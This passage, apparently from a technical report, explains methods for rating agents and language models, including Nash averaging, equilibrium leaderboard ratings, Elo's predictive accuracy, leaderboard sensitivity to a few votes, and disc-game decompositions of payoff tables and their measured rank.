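Nash averaging also has drawbacks, several of which Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge. The evaluator can't choose how much each task or opponent counts, and ratings can jump after a tiny change in the data. In one of their examples, three agents form a cycle, and the first gradually gains an advantage over the other two. All three have a rating of 0 until the advantage reaches a threshold. Just past it, the second agent's rating drops to −1.5, equivalent to an 18% chance of winning. When results are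 close to such a threshold, noise could lead to very different ratings from two runs of the same tests.

Lanctot and colleagues add that the method needs scores that are comparable across tasks, may ignore most tasks, and can be highly sensitive to which agents are included. They also question whether it should ignore copies of tasks, since repeating a task is one way to give it more weight. Their alternative treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) combines the two ideas by computing equilibria from rankings and grades, so scores from different tasks don't need a common scale. In its Atari test, the program Rainbow ranked highest even against the least favorable selection of games.

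The objection about weighting also applies to populations. If half the agents that a company's negotiator will meet are copies of one model, its results against that model should count for half. But those results shouldn't get that much weight if the copies are there only because a developer submitted eight versions to a leaderboard. The payoff table alone doesn't show which case applies.

### Equilibrium ratings for language models

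On Chatbot Arena, prompts can also be duplicated, because anyone can submit the same question many times. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, ICLR 2025) addresses this with a three-player game. One player picks a prompt, and two others, the king and the rebel, each pick a model to answer it. The king gets a higher payoff the better its model's answer is compared with the rebel's. The rebel's payoff is the opposite, with a penalty for picking the same model as the king. The prompt player gets a higher payoff when one answer is clearly better than the other.

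A model's rating is how much the king's payoff would change if the king switched to that model while the other players kept their equilibrium strategies. Models the king already uses at equilibrium are rated 0, the highest possible rating. Games like this can have many equilibria that give different ratings. The usual rule is to choose the most even equilibrium, but adding copies of a strategy can change which one that is. Liu and colleagues changed the measure of evenness so that identical strategies count as one.

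They tested the method on 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. At first the equilibrium ranking differed from Elo's by only a place or two for a few models. They then added redundant copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen sharply after 250 extra prompts, but its equilibrium rank was still first after 500.

Gemini was both the judge and the winner, and Liu and colleagues caution against reading the ranking as objective. The protection against exact copies follows from the mathematics and doesn't depend on the judge. Near-copies have no such guarantee, though the ratings changed only gradually in Liu and colleagues' tests. A small set of prompts that separate the best models also heavily influences the ratings.

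The method needs far more data than Elo. Eight judgments per prompt for each of the 136 pairs of models total 544,000 judgments. Liu and colleagues report that an ordinary computer can handle tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models, but that larger numbers would be difficult.

In a simulation from the same paper, developers kept releasing whichever new model got the highest rating. With Elo ratings, the models increasingly specialized in the skills most common among the prompts, while equilibrium ratings led them to improve across a wider range of skills. The simulation represented each model as a simple list of skill levels, so it illustrates the incentive but doesn't measure its strength in practice.

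Marris and colleagues avoid choosing between equilibria. They use coarse correlated equilibria, in which players may coordinate their choices and none can gain by committing in advance to a single strategy. Their method looks for the equilibrium that minimizes the largest gain from deviating, fixes the ratings of the strategies that reach that minimum, and repeats this for the rest. Each step is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. The ratings are unique, unaffected by copies, and defined for any number of players with any mix of shared and opposed interests. They could therefore rate negotiators or traders, which Elo can't, if someone has first measured the full payoff table.

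### Where Elo still predicts well

Elo's formula is rarely exactly right, but it often predicts better than more flexible methods. Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets, from chess to Chatbot Arena, and rejected it for all eight. They then compared how well five methods predicted each result from earlier ones. On seven of the datasets, the most accurate was Elo or one of two similar methods, Glicko and TrueSkill, which also describe each player's strength by a single number.

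A method's total prediction error comes from how badly its best possible version fits the data and how much it loses while learning its parameters. Elo may fit worse, but it has only one number per player to learn. Tang and colleagues show that its average loss from learning shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the number of players divided by the number of games. A method that learns each pairing separately has far more to learn, and in most large datasets the majority of pairs have never met.

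For Chatbot Arena, with 129 models and about 1.5 million votes, the differences in prediction error were tiny. The average error was 0.6607 for Elo, 0.6611 for multidimensional Elo and 0.6619 for a running win rate for each pair, on a scale where always predicting an even match scores 0.693. Multidimensional Elo did best on Hearthstone, a card game, where its error was 0.6847, compared with 0.6898 for Elo. Both datasets have about 180 results per pair on average, so the amount of data doesn't explain why the results differ. A likelier explanation is that matches between types of card deck are more cyclic than votes between language models.

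Elo is a sensible starting point for an evaluator with few results, and a baseline that any richer description should beat. But Elo can predict well on average and still make large errors in particular pairings, and equilibria may depend on those pairings.

### How few votes decide a leaderboard

Recent work has also examined how much a ranking depends on individual votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) introduced a test that searches for a small set of votes whose removal would change the order of the Bradley–Terry scores. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the test to added and reversed votes. The table gives the number of changes they needed to change which model ranked first.

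| Dataset | Votes | Votes removed | Votes reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, a sample with 64 models | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |

These are the most damaging votes a search could find. Randomly chosen changes barely affected the overall ranking. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the new order to be statistically clear, with confidence intervals that no longer overlapped, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average. A top place that depends on three votes mostly means the best two models are nearly tied, and a leaderboard could report them as tied. It also means a few dishonest votes could decide which model comes first.

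Removing a whole model is more revealing. If log-odds added up exactly, removing one model would change the others' relative ratings only through noise. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing an influential model can reorder much of the ranking. The cause could be noise, the uneven choice of pairings or real departures from the Bradley–Terry model, and the reordering alone does not show which.

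*Pluralistic Leaderboards* addresses another kind of stability, involving disagreement among users. It requires the top k models to be "locally stable" for every k, which roughly means that no sufficiently large group of users prefers some excluded model to all k included ones. Ranking by a single average score does not guarantee this, because a model that a large minority strongly prefers can still rank below several that most users find slightly better.

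## Splitting the table into a few components

The Hodge decomposition puts everything that ratings can't explain into one leftover table. With 50 agents, that table has 1,225 entries, as many as the original, so the split helps to interpret the results but doesn't compress them. The Schur form breaks an antisymmetric table into a sum of disc games and sorts them by size. If a few are much larger than the others, an evaluator can keep only those and describe each agent with a handful of numbers.

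### How a table breaks into disc games

Suppose each opponent in the four-agent table of log-odds has a weight, and each agent's total is the weighted sum of its log-odds against them. With weights of 0 on A, 1 on B, −1 on C and 1 on D, A's total is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the four totals are (3, −3, 0, 3). Dividing these totals by 3 gives a second list of weights, (1, −1, 0, 1), which produces totals of (0, −3, 3, −3). The table therefore turns the first list of weights into 3 times the second, and the second into −3 times the first.

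Every antisymmetric matrix M has such pairs, unless all its entries are 0. For any list of weights x, the product xᵀMx is 0, because the entry for i against j cancels the entry for j against i. So Mx is always perpendicular to x. The matrix −M² equals MᵀM, which is symmetric, so there is a full set of perpendicular lists that it only stretches, by factors that are never negative. Take one such list q, of length 1, with −M²q = ω²q and ω greater than 0, and let p = Mq/ω. Then p also has length 1, is perpendicular to q, and satisfies Mp = −ωq. In the plane of p and q, M makes a quarter turn and stretches by ω. Lists perpendicular to that plane stay perpendicular to it, so the same step works again on what remains. Repeating it until nothing is left gives

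M = ω₁(p₁q₁ᵀ − q₁p₁ᵀ) + ω₂(p₂q₂ᵀ − q₂p₂ᵀ) + …, with ω₁ ≥ ω₂ ≥ ….

Each term is a disc game. If each agent i is placed at the point (√ω p_i, √ω q_i), the entry for i against j is the cross product of their two points, ω(p_i q_j − q_i p_j). *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (Strang, Sewell and colleagues, 2022) interprets each disc game as a trade-off between strategies.

The numbers ω are the singular values of M, the factors by which it stretches perpendicular directions. Each one occurs twice, because M stretches both directions in a plane equally. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, so an antisymmetric matrix has even rank. In the four-agent table the singular values are 3, 3, 0 and 0, and a single disc game reproduces every entry.

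### Angle and distance

The two lists of weights found above give each agent's position in that disc game.

| Agent | Position | Angle | Distance from the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0° | 1 |
| D | (1, 1) | 45° | 1.41 |
| B | (−1, 1) | 135° | 1.41 |
| C | (0, −1) | 270° | 1 |

These positions differ from the ones that first defined the agents, but the cross products are the same. Writing r for distance and θ for angle, the log-odds of i beating j are

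r_i r_j sin(θ_j − θ_i).

An agent beats every agent less than half a turn counterclockwise from it, so A beats D and B but loses to C. The log-odds of the win are the product of the two agents' distances from the origin and the sine of the angle between them. D and B are both 1.41 from the origin and a quarter turn apart, where the sine is largest, so D beats B with log-odds of 1.41 × 1.41 × 1 = 2. A is 1 from the origin and 45° from D, so it beats D with log-odds of 1 × 1.41 × 0.71 = 1.

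An agent's squared distance from the origin is also proportional to the sum of the squared entries in its row. That sum is 6 for B and D and 3 for A and C. An agent at the origin would be even with everyone. Rotating the whole picture doesn't change the payoffs, since only the differences between angles matter.

### Why to keep the largest

The squared entries of M sum to 2(ω₁² + ω₂² + …). Dropping a disc game therefore adds 2ω² to the total squared error, so an evaluator who can keep only r of them should keep the r largest.

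The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem shows that no table of rank 2r, whether or not it comes from the Schur form, has a smaller total squared error than the one that keeps the r largest disc games. With n agents, any table of rank 2r gives totals of zero for n − 2r perpendicular, unit-length lists of weights. Its errors on those lists therefore equal the totals that M gives, and the squares of those totals add up to at least the sum of the n − 2r smallest squared singular values of M. Keeping the r largest disc games gives exactly that minimum error. The theorem assumes that every entry is known and that all errors count equally, which is rarely true of test results.

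Strang and colleagues illustrate such sums with rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, a five-move version of the game in which each move beats two others and loses to two. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the table has rank four, and its two disc games have ω of 3.08 and 0.73. The larger accounts for 95% of the sum of squared entries. On its own, it gives the right winner in all ten pairings, but the winning scores are 0.72 or 1.17 instead of 1. Adding the smaller disc game corrects both scores to 1.

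### Low rank does not mean transitive

An Elo table is a disc game in which every agent has a second coordinate of 1, because r_i × 1 − 1 × r_j is the difference in ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues showed in 2019 that rock-paper-scissors is a disc game with three points spaced evenly around the origin. Both tables have rank two, although one is perfectly transitive and the other is a pure cycle. A high rank doesn't show whether a table is cyclic either. The table below compares four imaginary populations of 50 agents.

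| Log-odds among 50 agents | Any cycles? | Rank | Share of squared entries in the largest disc game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between Elo ratings | No | 2 | 100% |
| A disc game with agents evenly spaced around a circle | Yes | 2 | 100% |
| Each agent beats everyone below it by the same margin | No | 50 | 83% |
| Agents in a ring, each beating only the next and drawing with the rest | Yes | 48 | 8% |

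The rank of 48 in the last row comes from a formula in the same 2019 paper, which gives n − 2 for a ring with an even number n of agents. The five largest disc games of that ring account for only 39% of the sum of the table's squared entries, so keeping a few of them leaves out most of that sum.

One ordering and one margin determine every result in the third population, yet it takes three disc games to account for 95% of the sum of squared entries and eight to account for 99%. Strang and colleagues explain in an appendix that the results jump from loss to win at an agent's own place in the order, and that disc games approximate this jump with many small corrections, as a sum of sine waves approximates a step. The number of components can therefore overstate how complicated a game is.

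A cycle in the table is also different from a cycle in one of its components. Bertrand and colleagues proved that a disc game is either wholly transitive or wholly cyclic, meaning that one cycle runs through all the agents. The game is cyclic if the origin is inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, and transitive if the origin is outside it. Their result leaves out the case where the origin is exactly on the edge. When the origin is inside, neighboring agents are less than half a turn apart, so each agent beats the next one counterclockwise and the last beats the first. In the four-agent game, A beats D, D beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Without C, the other three fit into less than half a turn and can be ranked A, D, B from strongest to weakest.

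Bertrand and colleagues also proved that at most one disc game in the Schur form is transitive. If a disc game is transitive, one can rotate it until every agent has a positive second coordinate. Two transitive disc games would therefore give two lists of positive second coordinates. But lists from different disc games in the Schur form are perpendicular, so the products of their matching entries must sum to zero, which is impossible if all the entries are positive. In the third population of the table, one disc game is transitive and the other 24 are cyclic, even though the full table has no cycles, so finding cyclic components does not prove that any three agents beat one another in a circle.

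Studies also differ in what they count as transitive. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2026) estimates that more than 70% of triplets in professional StarCraft II matches violate stochastic transitivity. This condition requires every player to do at least as well against a weaker opponent as against a stronger one. A triplet can violate it without forming a cycle, as in the example where Elo misranked three players who had a clear order.

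### Strength and consistency

After the rotation that makes every second coordinate positive, the log-odds in a transitive disc game take the form

v_i v_j (s_i − s_j).

Bertrand and colleagues call s an agent's strength and v its consistency. In any matchup, the stronger agent wins more than half the time. A consistent agent beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones, both by wide margins. If every v is 1, the formula reduces to Elo.

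This solves the misranking problem from the earlier example, in which the first player wins 55% against both others and the second wins 95% against the third. Strengths of 2, 1 and 0 with consistencies of 0.083, 2.43 and 1.21 reproduce all three results. The first player is the strongest, but its low consistency keeps its matches close. Other values fit equally well, but they all put the players in the same order. A single disc game can fit any antisymmetric table for three agents exactly, so the example doesn't show how well the formula predicts results.

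### Five ways to fit the components

The table gives the payoff or log-odds that several methods built on these ideas assign to agent i against agent j. N is the number of agents, and Σ sums over k disc games, except in the last row, where it sums over every agent m other than i and j.

| Method | Formula for i against j | Numbers per agent | What restricts the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blade-chest (2016) | Σ (a_i b_j − b_i a_j) | 2k | The choice of k and a penalty on the fit |
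| Multidimensional Elo (2018) | r_i − r_j + Σ (c_i d_j − d_i c_j) | 2k + 1 | Added lists sum to zero and are perpendicular to the ratings and to each other |
| Principal trade-off analysis (2022) | Σ ω (p_i q_j − q_i p_j) | 2k | All lists are perpendicular and the largest disc games come first |
| Disc decomposition (2023) | Σ (u_i v_j − v_i u_j) | 2k | All lists are perpendicular |
| Bayesian Hodge model (2026) | s_i − s_j + Σ Φ_ijm | (N − 1)/2 on average | A prior pulls the cyclic part toward zero |

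Chen and Joachims introduced the blade-chest model, in which each agent has a list of attacking traits (its blade) and one of defensive traits (its chest). An agent does well when its blade matches the opponent's chest. The lists need not be perpendicular, so many different sets of numbers produce the same predictions and the individual numbers have no fixed meaning. Lee and Chen note that the fitting procedure may also stop at a solution that isn't the best one. Their method covers the same tables but limits the sum of the singular values instead of the number of components. This allows many weak components alongside a few strong ones, and an algorithm can reliably find the best fit.

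Multidimensional Elo, from the paper that proposed Nash averaging, first removes the ratings and then approximates the remaining cyclic table with disc games. On the eight Go programs discussed earlier, Balduzzi and colleagues found that adding one disc game reduced the total squared error in the win probabilities by 83%. Multidimensional Elo can require an extra number per agent compared with the disc decomposition. For the four imaginary agents, it needs three numbers each instead of two, because it uses both ratings and cycles to represent what one disc game already covers. But when a table consists of Elo ratings plus one balanced cycle, multidimensional Elo needs three numbers per agent, while the disc decomposition may need four.

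Principal trade-off analysis applies the Schur form to a complete table to find out what the components mean. Strang and colleagues tried it on battle records for 735 characters from the Pokémon games. The largest disc game was transitive, and a character's place in the order closely followed its speed. The second grouped the characters by type, although the method had no information about types. The water, fire and grass groups formed a triangle around the origin, which matches the cycle the designers built into the game, where water beats fire, fire beats grass, and grass beats water.

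Components don't always have such clear meanings. In Colonel Blotto, two players divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game. With three equally valuable battlefields, swapping their labels changes nothing, and the disc games come in sets of three with the same ω. Any mixture of the three then fits equally well, so the trade-offs an analyst sees are partly arbitrary. Exact ties are rare outside symmetrical games, but noise in the results can also mix two components that are close in size.

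The disc decomposition fits the same kind of sum directly to the pairings that have results. It measures error using win probabilities, so it can handle an agent that won all its games, whose log-odds would be infinite.

The Bayesian Hodge model, by Okahara and colleagues, places no limit on rank. It has a rating for each agent and enough additional numbers to fit every possible pattern of cycles. For 50 agents that makes 49 + 1,176 = 1,225 free numbers, as many as there are pairings. To prevent overfitting, it uses the penalty mentioned earlier, a prior assumption that most of the cyclic numbers are close to zero. The model also gives the uncertainty of each number, which the other four do not do by themselves. But no result directly constrains the free numbers specific to an untested pairing, and Okahara and colleagues describe estimates for such pairings as extrapolation from the model.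 A low-rank model has no pairing-specific numbers, because each agent's coordinates apply to all its opponents.

### A test on hidden results

Adding parameters to a model never worsens its best fit to the results used to fit it, so a fair comparison needs a held-out test. Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the entries in each of many payoff tables, fitted several methods to the rest, and predicted the hidden entries. They started with artificial tables from a pure Elo game, a pure disc game, and mixtures of the two in log-odds. The figures below are typical errors on the hidden win probabilities, in percentage points, calculated from the mean squared errors they report.

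| Method | Numbers per agent | Elo game | Half and half | Disc game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 1 | Below 0.1 | 19 | 28 |
| Multidimensional Elo | 3 | 5 | 19 | 7 |
| Disc decomposition, one component | 2 | Below 0.1 | 18 | 0.2 |
| Disc decomposition, two components | 4 | Below 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 |

One disc game is enough for either pure game but hardly improves on Elo for the even mixture. With two disc games, the typical error falls to 5 points. An error of zero was possible, because the sum of two rank-two tables has rank at most four. The error on the entries used for fitting was almost as large, which suggests that the fitting algorithm caused the error rather than a shortage of data.

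The comparison is unfair to multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues defined in log-odds but this test applied to win probabilities. In log-odds, multidimensional Elo includes ordinary Elo as a special case, so it could have matched the pure Elo game exactly instead of missing by 5 points. Some of the disc decomposition's advantage therefore comes from the scale.

Bertrand and colleagues then tested the methods on a published collection of tables, most of them from games between AI programs. Averaged over all the tables, the disc decomposition predicted hidden entries better than Elo and multidimensional Elo, and it used fewer numbers per agent than multidimensional Elo. It improved on Elo most in games with strong cycles, such as Blotto and a simplified form of poker. For Connect Four and for Quoridor on a small board, adding components did not improve the predictions, and Bertrand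 and colleagues say they can't explain why. For two tables that contained only random results, each added component made the predictions worse because the model was fitting noise.

Results from human players were harder to predict. For StarCraft II, fitting a consistency for each player caused so much overfitting that Bertrand and colleagues added a penalty pulling every consistency toward 1, the value at which the method reduces to Elo. With the penalty, the method could predict better than Elo, but by a smaller margin than in games between programs. Evaluators with sparse or noisy results can expect similar overfitting and small gains, so it makes sense to choose the number of components by testing predictions on held-out results.

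### Games with shared gains

Everything so far assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss. If two negotiators can both profit, the payoff matrix P is no longer antisymmetric, but it splits into two parts:

S = (P + Pᵀ)/2 and A = (P − Pᵀ)/2.

The symmetric part S contains the average of the two sides' payoffs, or half their joint gain. The antisymmetric part A contains half the difference between them, or the first side's advantage. Adding S and A gives back P. *Decompositions of two player games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2011) treats symmetric matrices as games of common interest and antisymmetric ones as zero-sum games, and uses versions of rock-paper-scissors as examples. If a win scores 2 and a loss scores −1, each player in a decisive game gets 0.5 from the joint part, and the advantage adds 1.5 for the winner and subtracts 1.5 for the loser.

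The Schur form applies to A, so an analyst can rank agents by advantage or look for cycles in it. But such a ranking leaves out how much the two sides produce together. For example, suppose three agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. One always cooperates, one always defects, and the third plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first. The table shows the row agent's average payoff per round.

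| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Always defects | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |

Averaging each row, including the match against a copy, gives:

| | Average advantage | Average joint part | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | −0.83 | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| Always defects | 0.92 | 1.55 | 2.47 |
| Tit-for-tat | −0.08 | 2.38 | 2.30 |

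The agent that always defects ranks first by advantage, since it outscores both of the others, but last by joint gain. Two copies of it earn 1 each per round, while two copies of tit-for-tat earn 3 each. No ranking based on A could show this difference, because an agent's advantage over its own copy is always zero.

If players cared only about advantage, their choice of agent would also change. Always defecting would be best against every opponent, and the only equilibrium would be for both players to choose it. With the full payoffs, both players choosing tit-for-tat is also an equilibrium among these three agents, because a player who switched to always defecting would earn 1.4 instead of 3.

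Joint gains can matter even when they don't affect anyone's incentives. Suppose each agent j gives a fixed gift g_j to everyone it meets, so that agent i's payoff against j is g_j. Hwang and Rey-Bellet call a game like this passive, because a player's choice has no effect on its own payoff. Adding a passive game to another game leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, so a study of equilibria can ignore it. An evaluator who wants to know how well off a population will be has to include it, because everyone's payoff depends on the average gift. Ranking these agents by advantage would put those that give the least first.

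The gift example also shows that splitting a table can raise the rank. P has rank one, because every row is the same list of gifts. Its symmetric part, (g_i + g_j)/2, and its antisymmetric part, (g_j − g_i)/2, each have rank two unless all the gifts are equal. For a compact description it can be better to decompose P whole, using the singular value decomposition:

P_ij = σ₁ x_i1 y_j1 + σ₂ x_i2 y_j2 + ….

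The σ's are the singular values of P, which no longer have to come in pairs. The x's describe an agent by what it earns from others, and the y's describe it by what others earn from it. The gifts example needs only one term, in which every agent has the same x and a y proportional to its gift. Keeping the k largest terms again gives the best rank-k approximation of P in squared error.

The method also works when the two sides come from different lists, such as 30 buyers and 20 sellers. Balduzzi and colleagues showed in 2018 that the method is then equivalent to the Schur form of one antisymmetric table containing all 50 agents. This table has the buyers' payoffs against the sellers in one corner, the negatives of those payoffs in the opposite corner, and zeros elsewhere. Its ω's are the singular values of the buyers' matrix. The sellers' payoffs form a second matrix, which needs its own decomposition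 unless each seller's gain equals the buyer's loss.

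## How low the rank is in games that have been measured

Every antisymmetric table splits into disc games, but this reduces testing only if a few disc games reproduce most of the results. A table for 1,000 agents could need as many as 500. The number needed in practice depends on the game and the agents, so it has to be measured.

### Twelve tables

*Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2021) reports the rank of twelve payoff tables. The tables come from *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020), a study of how strength and cycles combine in games. Six of the games are mathematical constructions, and six have rules of play. The second group includes Hex, in which players race to connect opposite sides of a board, and Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker with one card per player. The AlphaStar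 table covers 888 agents from the league in which DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program.

| Game | Agents | Exact rank | k | k as a share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc game | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Transitive game | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Elo game | 1,000 | 38 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Blotto | 1,001 | 50 | 16 | 2% |
| 3-move parity game | 160 | 14 | 9 | 6% |
| Triangular game | 1,000 | 1,000 | 137 | 14% |
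| AlphaStar | 888 | 888 | 238 | 27% |
| Hex, 3 × 3 board | 766 | 764 | 232 | 30% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 880 | 880 | 285 | 32% |
| Kuhn poker | 64 | 64 | 24 | 38% |
| Normal Bernoulli game | 1,000 | 1,000 | 499 | 50% |
| Random game of skill | 1,000 | 1,000 | 515 | 52% |

Exact rank counts every singular value above zero. The numbers in the k column fit a looser count, the number of largest singular values needed to reach 80% of the sum of all singular values. For a strict ordering of 1,000 agents, in which each beats everyone below it by the same margin, this count is exactly 137, the figure for the Triangular game. The count is about 515 for a table built like the Random game of skill, which adds an independent random number to each difference in skill.

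Reaching 80% of the sum of the singular values is a demanding standard. In the strict ordering, one disc game accounts for 81% of the sum of squared entries, the measure used for the Schur form above, but reaching 80% of the sum of the singular values still takes 137 of them, because hundreds of small ones add up. A table of pure noise for 1,000 agents would have a k of about 540, or 54% of the agents. AlphaStar's k is 27% of its agents, which is well below that, but 238 is still a large number. The share also doesn't track how hard a game is for people, since it is higher for tic-tac-toe than for StarCraft II.

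Blotto's rank is 50, although there are 1,001 ways to divide ten troops among five battlefields. If the score is the number of battlefields won minus the number lost, each battlefield contributes a comparison between two numbers from 0 to 10. An 11-by-11 table of these comparisons has rank ten, so five battlefields give a rank of at most 50. With 20 troops, the number of possible divisions would rise to 10,626 but the rank only to 100. The limit of 50 depends on the score being a sum over battlefields, so it would no longer hold if only the overall winner counted.

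Du and colleagues give two general reasons to expect low rank. A payoff table may contain the same strategy several times, and agents with similar skills may get similar results against others. Repeated strategies can't explain much here, because Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 agents per game and removed duplicates.

### Why exact rank misleads

The Elo game has 1,000 players whose results follow Elo's formula exactly. Its log-odds have rank two. In exact arithmetic, its win probabilities have rank 1,000 as long as no two ratings are equal, because the conversion from log-odds is nonlinear and adds a small component in every remaining direction. Most of the resulting singular values are so small that rounding errors hide them, leaving a measured rank of 38. The k of 2 describes how the game works much better than the rank of 38 does.

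This is one argument for looking for low rank in log-odds. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* approximated the table for a simulated soccer game on three scales and then ranked the agents, and the ranking error was generally lowest with log-odds. One game is not enough to establish which scale is best, and log-odds have the disadvantage of uneven noise.

Noise raises the measured rank in Kuhn poker. The payoff table has full rank, 64, but its entries are averages over 100 simulated games. In the usual three-card version, an agent's choices affect its expected winnings through only two numbers for each card it might hold. With a constant, that makes seven numbers per seat, or 14 for an agent that plays both. A table of exact expected winnings would therefore have a rank of at most 14, however many agents it included, so at least 50 of the measured table's 64 dimensions come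 from sampling error.

### The noise floor

An evaluator can estimate how large a component must be to stand out from noise. Suppose each pairing of n agents has an independent error with standard error s. For large n, the errors alone produce singular values up to about

2s√n.

With 100 agents and 100 games per pairing, s is about 0.05 and the noise floor is 2 × 0.05 × 10 = 1.

If the agents in a real cycle are evenly spaced around a circle and the cycle shifts win probabilities by at most a, its disc game has ω = an/2. With 100 agents, a cycle that shifts win probabilities by up to 0.3 has ω = 15, far above the floor. One that shifts them by up to 0.01 has ω = 0.5, which is too small for the evaluator to detect.

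Noise inflates k as well as the exact rank. Adding the errors to the table with the strong cycle raises its exact rank to 100, and the 80% rule then gives a k of about 40. Yet only one disc game is real, and it still accounts for about 95% of the sum of squared entries. AlphaStar's k could reflect a few strong components and a lot of noise, or many weak components that are real. The two counts in the table above can't distinguish these cases. Du and colleagues found that a rank of 32 was enough to approximate AlphaStar when they filled in missing entries, which suggests that many of the 888 dimensions matter little.

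A single cycle below the floor does little harm to predictions, since it changes no win probability by more than one percentage point. But a table for 100 agents has room for 49 such cycles, which together would shift a typical entry by about five percentage points. Noise shifts entries by the same amount, and the singular values would look much like those from noise alone. Playing 1,600 games per pairing instead of 100 would lower the floor to 0.25, so that a cycle with ω = 0.5 would stand out. This would take about 7.9 million games in all.

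Adding agents also helps, because the floor grows with the square root of n while a shared pattern grows with n. With 1,000 agents and still 100 games per pairing, the floor is about 3.2 and the faint cycle reaches 5. This takes far more games, nearly 50 million, but a large table of noisy entries can reveal a pattern that no single pairing shows.

### Cycles at different levels of strength

Rank describes the table as a whole, whereas Czarnecki and colleagues asked where in the table the cycles are. They hypothesized that games of skill resemble a spinning top standing on its point. Height represents strength, and width represents how many cycles exist among agents of that strength. The top is widest in the middle because there are many ways to be mediocre but few ways to play perfectly or as badly as possible.

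The width was measured by Nash clustering. The first cluster contains the agents with positive weight in a Nash equilibrium over the whole population, using the equilibrium that spreads weight most evenly if there are several. Those agents are then removed, and the procedure repeats on the rest until no agents remain. Every cluster contains one agent if the agents are strictly ordered, whereas all three moves in rock-paper-scissors fall into a single cluster.

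Cluster sizes, like rank, depend on the payoff scale. With win probabilities, three of the four imaginary agents, A, B and C, are in the first cluster, and D is in the second because it wins slightly less than half the time against their mix. With log-odds, D breaks even against that mix, so it joins the most even equilibrium and all four agents form one cluster.

Czarnecki and colleagues applied the method to nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Go and StarCraft II. The profiles matched the hypothesis, with small clusters among the strongest and weakest agents and larger ones in between. They caution that noise alone enlarges the clusters in an Elo game, which has no cycles, because a few chance results make weaker agents appear to beat stronger ones. They also caution that the AlphaStar results describe the league DeepMind trained rather than StarCraft itself, since people or other programs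 may play in ways that no league member did.

In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) looked for the same shape in xiangqi (Chinese chess). They collected more than 10,000 games between people on an online platform, grouped the players by Elo rating, and treated each group as one agent. Both the Nash clusters and the number of three-way cycles were largest in the middle of the Elo range.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten thousand games among 50 rating groups, for instance, would average about eight per pair of groups, so chance would create many cycles among groups of similar strength. Where two groups had no games against each other, Li and colleagues filled in the entry with Elo's prediction, and Elo predictions alone can't form a cycle. Averaging over everyone in a rating group also hides differences in style, the most plausible source of real cycles.

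Counting three-way cycles also favors agents in the middle of the ranking for arithmetic reasons, so the count would peak there even if coin flips decided every result. An agent belongs to a three-way cycle only if it beats one of the other two members and loses to the other, so its number of cycles can't exceed its wins times its losses. Among 50 agents, one that beats 25 and loses to 24 can be in up to 600 cycles, while one that beats 45 and loses to 4 can be in at most 180.

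Li and colleagues also report a cycle among three successive versions of a xiangqi program that learned by playing itself. The first beat the second 62% of the time, the second beat the third 54%, and the third beat the first 63%. With about 100 games per pair, 54% is within one standard error of an even match, so the cycle may not be real. But the results still contradict Elo. If log-odds added, as Elo assumes, the third version would have beaten the second about 73% of the time, but it won only 46%.

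A game shaped like a spinning top can have high or low rank. Suppose the log-odds that one agent beats another are the difference in their ratings plus one disc game, and agents of middling strength are farthest from the disc game's center. The cycles are then widest among those agents, and the rank is at most four. The Random game of skill has rank 1,000 but can produce the same shape, because when most agents have middling skill, each of them has many near-equals, and random advantages decide those matches. So the shape suggests where ratings alone will predict badly, but not how many more numbers per agent are needed to predict well.

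The shape also gives no reason to expect few cycles among today's best AI agents. It narrows near the best possible play, and the best agents available for a hard game may be far from that. In negotiation, nobody knows how good the best possible play is.

### Components in poker, Blotto and Pokémon

Strang and colleagues built principal trade-off analysis on the Schur form. The method measures each component by its share of the sum of squared entries. They applied it to Kuhn poker with decks of 3 to 13 cards. For each deck, they trained an agent until it was close to equilibrium, then generated a population by randomly varying its choices.

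| Cards in the deck | Decision probabilities per agent | Largest disc game | Second | Third | Fourth | Disc games needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 49% | 30% | 12% | 8% | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 50% | 23% | 13% | 8% | 4 |
| 7 | 28 | 49% | 25% | 11% | 7% | 4 |
| 13 | 52 | 46% | 25% | 10% | 8% | 5 |

The number of choices that define an agent more than quadruples from the smallest deck to the largest, but the number of disc games needed for 90% rises only from three to five. The two largest disc games represent the same trade-offs as the deck grows, one between bluffing and honest play and the other between trusting an opponent's bet and calling it. With any number of cards, a player who bluffs does well against a trusting opponent and badly against a suspicious one.

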